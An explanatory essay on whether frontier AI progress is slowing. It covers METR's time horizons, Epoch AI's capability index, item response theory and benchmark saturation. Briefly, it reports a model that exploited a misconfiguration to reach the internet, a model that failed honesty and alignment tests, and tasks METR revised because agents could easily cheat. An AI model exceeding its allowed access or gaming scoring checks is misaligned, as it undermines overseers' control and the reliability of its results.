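# Is frontier AI progress slowing, and why are tasks hard enough to measure it scarce?

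## What a slowdown would be, and how progress is measured

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep releasing new ones. Researchers inside and outside those companies try to measure how much better each is than the last by giving successive models the same tasks and comparing the results. This method works only while the best models still fail some of the tasks, and such tasks have become scarce. This shortage is one reason informed people disagree about whether progress is speeding up or levelling off.

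The disagreement sharpened in November 2026. Writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Almost immediately, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the best-known charts of AI progress overstate what models do in real work, by a factor of about 33 when he compared them with OpenAI's internal records.

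Two weeks earlier, METR had concluded from a study inside Anthropic that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as before. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects the reactions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", meaning a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders could not check much of the basis for the alarm.

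METR and Naam contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. METR's trend is based mostly on tidy tasks that a program can score, while Naam's figures come from untidy work inside companies. Models could be improving quickly at tasks like METR's and still be of limited help with that company work.

### How a test of an AI model works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark might have 200 programming problems, each with hidden checks that a correct program must pass. A model that solves 150 of them scores 75%. If its successor solves 180, it scores 90%. The comparison is fair as long as the problems haven't changed and weren't in either model's training data.

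Some benchmarks ask for a single answer. Others test agents, which are models that work on a task over many steps with tools such as a terminal or a browser. An agent told that a login page crashes opens the code, looks for the fault, edits a file, runs the program, reads the new error message and tries again. Software called a scaffold carries the model's commands to the tools and brings back the results. An agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so METR runs each task six times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

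To measure how hard a task is, testers need a human baseline, which is the time skilled people take or the score they get on the same task. Suppose three programmers finish a task in one, two and four hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, here the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, and counts this as a two-hour task. From many such tasks it computes a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours without knowing the project, not to what someone who already knows it could do.

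Almost everything in this dispute depends on whether a program can score a task. Fixing the login page is a verifiable task because a program can try to log in and report within seconds whether the repair worked. Choosing which of three research projects a laboratory should fund is a judgement task. Only informed people can assess the choice, they may disagree, and the evidence may take a year to arrive.

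Verifiable tasks also make good training material. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes the steps found in successful attempts more likely. If two of 16 attempts at a coding puzzle pass the checks, the model is adjusted toward the steps in those two, and after enough rounds on enough puzzles, passing attempts become common. A task set up with automatic scoring for this purpose is called a training environment. The procedure needs a vast number of scores, which would be prohibitively expensive to get from a committee instead of a program. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to training on verifiable tasks, and gives choosing a new research direction as an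 example of work to which the method is hard to apply.

Tasks with easily checked answers are convenient for both testing and training models, so tests tend to cover the areas where improvement is fastest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up on tasks with less checkable answers. Naam calls this focus on checkable tasks a selection bias in benchmarks, and he seems right on that point. The bias limits how far the measured trend can be generalised to other tasks, but gives no reason to doubt the trend on the tasks tested.

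### Four claims under one name

The most literal claim of a slowdown is that models still improve, but by a smaller factor each year than before. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computation. Even if that forecast is correct, models would keep getting much better. METR reported no sign that the exponential growth was slowing, on a page whose latest measurement dates from May 2026.

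Someone else may accept that growth continues but object that each step costs more. Suppose every doubling of the time horizon takes four months, as the last one did, but costs three times as much as the one before, rising from 100 million dollars to 300 million and then 900 million. Progress would be steady over time but would slow sharply relative to spending. It would also slow over time once spending stopped tripling every four months.

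According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration. But TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR, which was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic. The two findings conflict only if the extra money went into training runs, since more money for staff, data or experiments would fit both.

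A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, usually near the top, that it no longer tells them apart. If three successive models score 96%, 97% and 97%, the third may be no better than the second, or it may be far better at things the benchmark does not contain. A saturated benchmark is therefore poor evidence for or against a slowdown. Results also become less reliable before scores flatten. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that as models succeeded at more of the tasks in METR's suite, the results came to depend more on the analyst's choices. Correcting a single modelling mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. In April 2026, Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. The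 remedy is harder tasks, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, another LessWrong post, argues that these cost more with every generation of models.

The remaining claim is about usefulness at work, which may lag behind test scores. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing METR's chart with the suggestion, often explicit, that models may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR warns against that reading. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas most jobs involve other people, knowledge of what has gone before, and results that no algorithm can grade. Agents scored substantially lower when METR's researchers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

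AI's performance in practice can lag and still be improving. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that take a human two to four hours doubled from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, though that is still far short of a researcher who can be left alone with the work. Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those in coding the systems that serve finished models to users. Anyone who reports that AI "disappoints in practice" still has to say whether its performance is low, has stopped improving, or is only lower than someone forecast.

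### Pauses by decision

Some of the slowing in 2026 was deliberate, so it is not evidence of a technical limit. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The same month OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them exploited a misconfiguration to reach the internet. It resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October with internet access barred, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*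 (2026). It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). By early December OpenAI's pause was over and discussion had turned to rules for future pauses. TheZvi's *AI #197* notes a second essay by Amodei, with a five-part plan for legislation, and a proposal by OpenAI to track the pace of progress through the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, had meanwhile called for a pause until security and alignment are in much better shape, according to TheZvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Decisions like these can still distort measurements of progress, because a model that a company withholds leaves no point on a public chart, and readers might mistake the gap for a technical limit.

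### Hours and doublings

Growth in time horizons has slowed if the doubling time has lengthened. A horizon that starts at H and doubles every d months reaches H × 2^(t/d) after t months. With a doubling time of four months, it doubles three times a year, which is eightfold growth. The invented series below starts from a horizon of one hour.

| Year | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of the year | Gain in hours | Growth factor |
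|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 8 hours | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 months | 64 hours | 56 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 months | 256 hours | 192 | 4 |

The horizon gains more hours in the third year than in the first two combined, even though it is doubling more slowly. On a linear scale, where each step up the axis adds the same number of hours, the third year is the steepest part of the curve. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the hours by the same number, the first two years form a straight line and the third bends below it. Both are accurate, but the logarithmic scale is the right one for this question because its slope is the number of doublings per year. *METR Time Horizons* describes a change from threefold to tenfold growth a year, which means the doubling time fell from about seven and a half months to about three and a half.

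The logarithmic scale also separates errors in the level of the horizons from errors in their growth rate, which critics tend to conflate. If slow human baselines made every horizon too high by the same factor, correcting them would move the whole line down without changing its slope. In a reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while no variation of the analysis moved the doubling time by as much as 10%. If Naam's factor of 33 stayed constant, it would amount to about five doublings, so real work would trail the chart by about twenty months, at four months per doubling, and then follow the same path. Naam's more damaging contention is that the gap is widening, which is a claim about the slope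 and needs measurements of real work over time to support it.

A straight line on a logarithmic scale can mislead, because equal multiples need not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between about two and thirty minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A series of models passing through that range would show a burst of apparent progress that owed a good deal to the choice of unit.

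Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a unit of AI capability comparable to the degree Celsius, which is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. Scores can usually be used to rank models, he argues, but not to measure how much better one is than another, and every claim that progress is accelerating or has hit a wall requires that measurement. His objection is sound against any claim that "capability" as such has doubled. It is weaker against the narrower claim that the length of a certain kind of task that models can complete has doubled, because hours of human work mean something whether or not they track an underlying ability. A benchmark percentage has no comparable meaning outside the benchmark, and it can't rise above 100.

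## Why scores on one test flatten, and what many tests combined show

Because no score can rise above 100%, the gains on any benchmark must shrink as models near the top, however fast the models are improving. Educational testers worked out the arithmetic decades ago under the name of item response theory, and AI researchers now borrow it. The theory gives every test-taker an ability, a, and every item (a single question or task) a difficulty, d, on the same scale. The chance of success is

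p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success, p, is one half. Each further unit of ability multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by about 2.7. A plot of p against ability is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

### Steady progress on a single test

Suppose a benchmark has 50 items, all of difficulty 0, and each year's best model is exactly one unit more able than the last.

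| Year | Ability | Expected score | Gain in points | Standard error of the ability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 5% | | 0.67 |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 7 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 15 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 23 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 23 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 2 | 88% | 15 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 3 | 95% | 7 | 0.67 |

Someone looking only at the score would see progress speed up until year 4 and slow down from year 6. Both changes would be artefacts of the curve, because the same growth in ability that earlier added 23 points adds only 7 in the last step. Near the top, the failure rate is a better guide to progress than the score. It falls from 27% to 12% to 5%, so each model fails less than half as often as the one before it.

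Estimates of ability also become less precise as scores approach 100%. On a test of n items, luck typically moves a score by √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing that by the slope of the curve, p(1 − p), gives the error in ability, 1/√(n p(1 − p)). With 50 items and a score of 50%, luck moves the score by about 7 percentage points and the curve rises by 25 points per unit of ability, so the error is about 0.28 units. At 95%, luck moves the score by only about 3 points, which makes the score look more precise, but the curve rises by less than 5 points per unit, so the error in ability grows to about 0.65.

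Testers call n p(1 − p) the information in the test. To get the error for the model in year 7 back down to 0.28, the benchmark would need about 280 items of difficulty 0 or 50 items of difficulty 3. Each hard item gives more information about that model than five of the old ones, so a shortage of hard tasks matters much more than a shortage of tasks in general.

The LessWrong essay *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a test whose items share one difficulty is sensitive over a narrow range, while one that mixes easy and hard items covers a wide range but has only a few items at each level. Suppose the 50 items were split into five groups of ten, at difficulties −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The error would fall from 0.67 to 0.47 for a model of ability 3, but rise from 0.28 to 0.45 for a model of ability 0.

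Wrong answer keys lower the highest score a model can get by answering correctly. If 5 of the 50 items have a wrong answer on file, a perfect model scores 90%, and the year 7 model scores about 86% instead of 95%. A reader would see 14 points of room for improvement where only 4 remain. A score above 90% would be suspicious, because a model could get there only by matching wrong answers, through luck or training on them. For one of its indices, Epoch AI corrects for known guessing rates and ceilings by rescaling each score to the range between them, which would turn that 86% back into 95%. The correction works only if somebody has checked how many items are faulty.

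### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to count the saturated benchmarks and find out why some last longer. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores cluster well below that level, they call this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. They leave human performance out of the definition because models can all beat the human score and still differ clearly from one another.

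The team found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. It kept those with sustained use, clear scoring rules and current leaderboards, then added others to fill gaps. The final set had 60 text benchmarks, which 23 researchers annotated for 14 properties related to saturation, including age, size, language and who wrote the items.

The researchers score each benchmark's saturation as exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The result is 1 when the two models tie and falls toward 0 as their scores move apart. They count 0.7 and above as high saturation. By that measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, 14 of them very highly. The saturated share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those older than five years, though that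 trend was not statistically significant on its own. When the researchers analysed all the benchmark properties together, age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

The figure of nearly half depends heavily on one assumption. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, the team replaced the number of items in its formula with the square root of that number. If a benchmark has 400 items and the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%, the formula treats it as a 20-item test and gives 0.84, so it counts as saturated. With all 400 items, the result would be 0.03, and the benchmark would count as one that still separates the leaders. When Akhtar and colleagues tried using the full item counts, the ranking of the 60 benchmarks barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five categories. The study is therefore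 decent evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but weak evidence for any particular share being saturated.

The finding about size also follows partly from the formula. The same scores of 92% and 88% on a benchmark of 10,000 items would give 0.41 instead of 0.84, because a larger test has a smaller standard error. Larger tests do separate models better, but this could be shown without studying 60 benchmarks. The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are. A benchmark on which five models all scored about 30% would count as saturated, so some of the 29 may reflect stagnation, or faulty items like those OpenAI found in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

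### Does hiding the test data help?

The study found that benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, while hiding the test data appeared to make no difference. In slides for the same paper, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) list the idea that private test sets protect against saturation among the myths the study busted.

The data can't support that, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Suppose privacy had no effect and each of the four had the same 48% chance of being saturated as the rest. All four would still escape saturation about 7% of the time, so even if none had saturated, a simple count would not have shown a significant difference at the usual 5% level. If two of the four had saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the saturation rate of private benchmarks would have run from 7% to 93%. The researchers compared index values, which uses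 more of the information in the data than a count does, but they still had only four private benchmarks to compare with 56 others, so their failure to find a difference is very weak evidence that none exists.

More private benchmarks would help, but they wouldn't settle whether privacy slows saturation, because makers do not choose at random which test sets to hide. A maker has more reason to hide the items if it expects developers to focus on raising their scores, which would also make the benchmark saturate sooner. Privacy could therefore slow saturation even if a comparison like this one shows no benefit. Besides, makers hide test data mainly to stop models from memorising the answers. A private benchmark can saturate because models have learned the skill it tests, and in that case hiding the data served its purpose.

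The case for expert curation has the same weakness, to a lesser degree. The crowdsourced benchmarks in the sample were older on average, and Akhtar and colleagues accept that age may explain part of the difference. One of their examples of endurance is ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles on coloured grids, but in their slides they give its first version as an example of stagnation that a breakthrough ended.

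### Joining many tests into one scale

A single benchmark can track progress only while the best models score in its middle range. Covering a longer period requires connecting old, easy benchmarks to new, hard ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did this for around 40 benchmarks and 200 models, with funding and co-authors from Google DeepMind. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, maintains the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score fitted to its results on many benchmarks. Anthropic has its own version, which METR used in its assessment of the company, according to the website Globaia.

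Scores on different tests can be compared through models that took more than one. Suppose model A took only an easy test and scored 50%, while model C took only a hard test and scored 73%. These scores can't be compared directly, but model B took both tests and scored 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one.

If the easy test's difficulty is set at 0, the S-shaped curve converts A's 50% on that test to an ability of 0 and B's 88% to an ability of 2. B's 27% on the hard test puts that test one unit above B, at 3. C's 73% on the hard test puts C one unit above it, at 4. C is therefore four units ahead of A, although the two never took the same test.

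An inflated score for one model can distort the results for others. In the same example, suppose B's developer had trained it on problems very like those in the hard test, and B had scored 50% there instead of 27%. The method would then rate the hard test at 2 and C at 3, reducing the measured progress from A to C by a quarter. The real index has many models connecting the tests, so one inflated score has less effect, but the error would not average out if all developers trained their models this way.

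Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index counts 41 benchmarks. A statistical program looks for the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce the whole table of scores at once, instead of working along a chain from A to C. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the program also estimates a slope for each benchmark, because a small gain in capability raises the score much more on some benchmarks than on others. With capability C, difficulty D and slope α, the expected score is 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D))). The program uses only the scores, without release dates or the amount of computation that went into each model, so any trend over time comes from the scores rather than from an assumption.

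Combining benchmarks lets the index measure progress for longer than a single test can, but it still needs tasks that the best models fail. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores, after adjustment, fall between 10% and 90%. If the best models passed 90% on all but three of the benchmarks, they would drop out of the index.

### What an ECI point is worth

Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, stretching and shifting the results so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The ratio of two scores has no meaning, so GPT-5 is not 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as a day at 15 degrees Celsius is not 50% warmer than a day at 10.

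A difference between ECI scores is meaningful only in terms of a particular benchmark. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, each additional ECI point multiplies a model's odds of success by about 1.23. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models must solve by writing code, the slope is 0.08, so each point multiplies the odds by about 1.08. Epoch AI describes an ECI value on its own as an abstract number and publishes curves that convert it into expected scores on each benchmark.

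In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an ECI of 139 and GPT-5 mini has an ECI of 144. On a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58% and GPT-5 mini scored 87%. On FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems written by mathematicians, they scored 3% and 20%. GPT-5 mini's five-point ECI lead thus corresponded to a lead of 29 percentage points on the mock AIME and 17 on FrontierMath. But the index uses the odds of success, and by that measure GPT-5 mini's lead was larger on FrontierMath, where its odds were about eight times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, compared with about five times on the mock AIME.

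If the curve is right, equal steps on the index are equal steps in the odds of success. They may or may not be equal steps in anything else. Lewis's complaint that AI capability has no thermometer also applies to the ECI, because a different mathematical curve would have stretched some parts of the scale and squeezed others. The safest statements therefore compare the frontier's pace in two periods on the same scale, though even these depend on the scale working the same way in both periods.

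A single number also hides differences between fields. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had the top overall score, 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics, but its 164 on software engineering was below Fable 5.1's 167. Someone using the overall index to choose a model for programming would have picked the wrong one. Ho and colleagues call the single number an oversimplification. They add that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks and that benchmarks seldom capture the complexity of real work.

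### How long a hard benchmark lasts

We can use the slopes to calculate how long a benchmark stays useful. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Models without this feature had improved by 6 points a year. In the table, a benchmark's useful life is the time it takes for scores to rise from 20% to 80%.

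| Benchmark | ECI points from 20% to 80% | Useful life at 6 points a year | Useful life at 14 points a year | Expected score at an ECI of 166 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 13 | 2.2 years | 11 months | 99% |
| WeirdML | 35 | 5.8 years | 2.5 years | 84% |

The two benchmarks are equally difficult by one measure, since a model needs an ECI of about 145 to score 50% on either, but ARC-AGI saturates faster. It separates models sharply when their ability is close to its level of difficulty, but it soon stops being useful. WeirdML lasts longer but distinguishes less well between models that are close together. At the current pace, a benchmark on which scores rise steeply is useful for less than a year after the first respectable scores, and making and checking the items can take a good part of a year.

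Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of questions that academic specialists wrote to be too hard for the models of early 2025. In June 2026, the top score was near 50%, where a test is most informative. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, measured 53% for Claude Fable 5, more than seven points ahead of the next model, with refusals and fallbacks on 9% of the tasks. If the test's slope lies between those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, the best models will need between 10 and 26 more ECI points to reach 90%, which would take eight months to just under two years at 14 points a year. This estimate assumes that enough of the answer keys are correct for 90% to be attainable.

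### The frontier from 2023 to November 2026

The index shows no clear slowdown in the period it covers. The scores below come from Epoch AI's table of models, and each interval has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
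| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | set by convention |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The best score rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. These rates depend on the endpoints chosen. Starting from o1 instead of o1-mini lowers the earlier rate to 11.5, which would make progress appear to speed up. Splitting the record at OpenAI's o3, which scored 147.1 in April 2025, gives 17.6 points a year before it and 13.4 after, which would make progress appear to slow down. With so few record-holders and such wide intervals, none of these comparisons is good evidence of a change of pace, and Epoch AI describes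 the rise since September 2024 as linear. GPT-6 Astra continued the rise with a score of 166 in September, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 had taken the top two places. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee when Epoch tried them on tasks from its own work.

The most recent steps are also the least certain. Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, but the intervals are about six points wide, so nobody can be confident that it was the better model. Scores also change after publication, because every new result changes the estimated difficulties of the benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the source for the table above and 162 in Lee's comparison. Comparing an old score from one edition with a new score from another may therefore suggest a point of progress that didn't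 happen.

The early rows show that a large gain can follow a flat stretch. The best score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. The intervals are wide enough to hide a gain of several points, but an observer in early 2024 could fairly have said that progress had stalled. Within the next year, the best score rose by 16 points.

### A jump or a faster climb

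Epoch AI's April 2026 study examined the speed-up after 2024 using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was one straight line, meaning a constant pace. Another consisted of two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third allowed one break wherever it best fitted the data. The other five curved upward, ranging from a line that steepens very gently to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date.

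A flexible curve can always fit the past closely, so the researchers judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and compared its forecast with the scores of later models. They then added one model at a time, refitting the curve and making a new forecast each time, until they reached the end of the data. They compared the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each cut-off. They also repeated the test with four ways of selecting the data, since a company that releases models more often can seem to be progressing faster, and dropped observations to see whether a different curve predicted best.

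A single straight line forecast poorly on three of the four measures. Across those three, the best forecasts came from a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and improving two to three times as fast. Several of the upward curves did nearly as well, so the study establishes that progress sped up but not what shape the growth has. The three measures are also not fully independent, because FrontierMath and the mock AIME are used in both the ECI and the mathematics index.

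WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its index best. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions developers have not been training them for. If so, the exception supports the suspicion that progress has sped up mainly on the kinds of tasks developers train for. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, which may be too little to detect a change of pace even if one occurred.

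The pair of lines fits two explanations. Reasoning models may have brought a one-off jump, after which progress would return to its old pace and the apparent acceleration would fade, or they may have brought a lasting increase in the rate of progress. The ECI can now distinguish between the two. If o1, at 142.7 in December 2024, had marked the top of a jump and the old pace of 6 points a year had then resumed, the best score in June 2026 would have been about 151.5. It was 162.5, which is 11 points higher and far outside the margin of error, so the jump alone does not explain the record.

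It is less clear whether reasoning models caused the faster rate. The researchers already knew in 2026 when the break had come, so a curve with a break at the arrival of reasoning models benefited from hindsight. Epoch AI also notes other changes in the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dates a 90% acceleration of the ECI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out.

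Models without reasoning improved by an average of 6 points a year, but unevenly. Their scores were flat in the year after GPT-4, then the best score rose 11 points, from 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 137.6 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. This also suggests that part of the acceleration came from something that improved models both with and without reasoning. That weakens any forecast that fast progress will end when a single technique is exhausted, although it doesn't show how long the other causes will last.

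A change in pace would take time to show up. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of the rate within two to three months. A slowdown is harder to detect. If the pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the best score would be 3.5 points above the old trend after three months, but if it halved to 7, the score would take six months to fall 3.5 points below. The intervals for recent models extend about three points either way, although some of that uncertainty is common to all of them and matters less when comparing models. If progress had halved in September 2026, the index would have been less than two points below its trend at the start of December, too little to distinguish from noise.

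## METR's time horizon and its shortage of long tasks

Epoch AI's index can show how fast the frontier is moving, but a gain of five points doesn't show what a model can now do. METR's time horizon is famous in large part because it measures progress in hours of human work, which readers already understand. Its tasks also have to meet stricter requirements, because METR needs tasks that the newest models still fail and has to know how long each one takes a skilled person.

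### From the stopwatch to the trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) sets out the method with a suite of 170 tasks, which METR now calls Time Horizon 1 (TH1). Of these, 66 are single steps from a programmer's work that take people between one and thirty seconds, such as identifying the shell script from a list of four file names. Another 97, mostly from a collection called HCAST, take between a minute and 30 hours. One of these, a 56-minute task, is to write a program that converts data files to another format, working out the rules from examples. The other seven are eight-hour machine-learning research problems from a collection called RE-Bench.

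The researchers first timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. They gathered more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. People also struggled with the longer tasks, succeeding in only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench. The researchers had no timings for 21 tasks, so they estimated the lengths of those themselves.

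Agents then attempted each task about eight times (METR now uses six runs), and the researchers counted each attempt as a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, an attempt succeeded if the agent reached the target people had aimed for or, on RE-Bench, the average score people reached in about eight hours.

From these results METR fits a curve for each model:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

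Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the S-shaped curve of item response theory, except that METR sets a task's difficulty beforehand from the time it takes a person, whereas Epoch AI's program estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores. A statistical program then finds the h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures.

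Under the formula, a model with a horizon of four hours and a β of 1 has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, a 50% chance on a four-hour task and a 20% chance on a sixteen-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Among the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

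A 50% horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, not its chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people therefore predicts a model's success rate over many tasks much better than its success on any one of them.

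The last step is to plot the best models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fit a straight line. On the line fitted to models from 2019 to early 2025, horizons doubled every 207 days. The models ranged from GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, to o3, with 110 minutes. The researchers resampled the families of related tasks, the tasks within them and the individual runs 10,000 times, which gave a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time.

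Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of this line more than any point on it. Two tasks that take people equally long can differ widely in difficulty for a model. If the chosen tasks happened to be easy for models, every horizon would rise together, with little effect on the slope.

METR's researchers also read a sample of failed runs to see what had changed as horizons grew. A GPT-4 model from late 2023 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while OpenAI's o1 did so in only 2 of 32. o1 gave up too early in 16, compared with 8 for GPT-4, although o1's failures came on harder tasks. Recovering from mistakes matters more on longer tasks because there are more chances to make them.

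### Thirty-one long tasks

Only 14 of the 170 tasks behind METR's original time horizons took people eight hours or longer, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January 2026 METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), with 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because an instruction was confusing, a scoring program had errors or an agent could easily cheat.

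TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, more than twice as many as the previous suite. But METR had measured human times for only five of them, one fewer than in the previous suite, and estimated the lengths of the other 26. All 73 added tasks came from HCAST and had since passed METR's quality checks, so METR enlarged the suite by using up existing tasks rather than writing new ones.

Changing the tasks changed the horizons measured for the same models. The table gives the 50% horizons, in minutes, that METR published in January.

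| Model | On TH1 | On TH1.1 | 95% interval on TH1.1 | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 | 2.2 |
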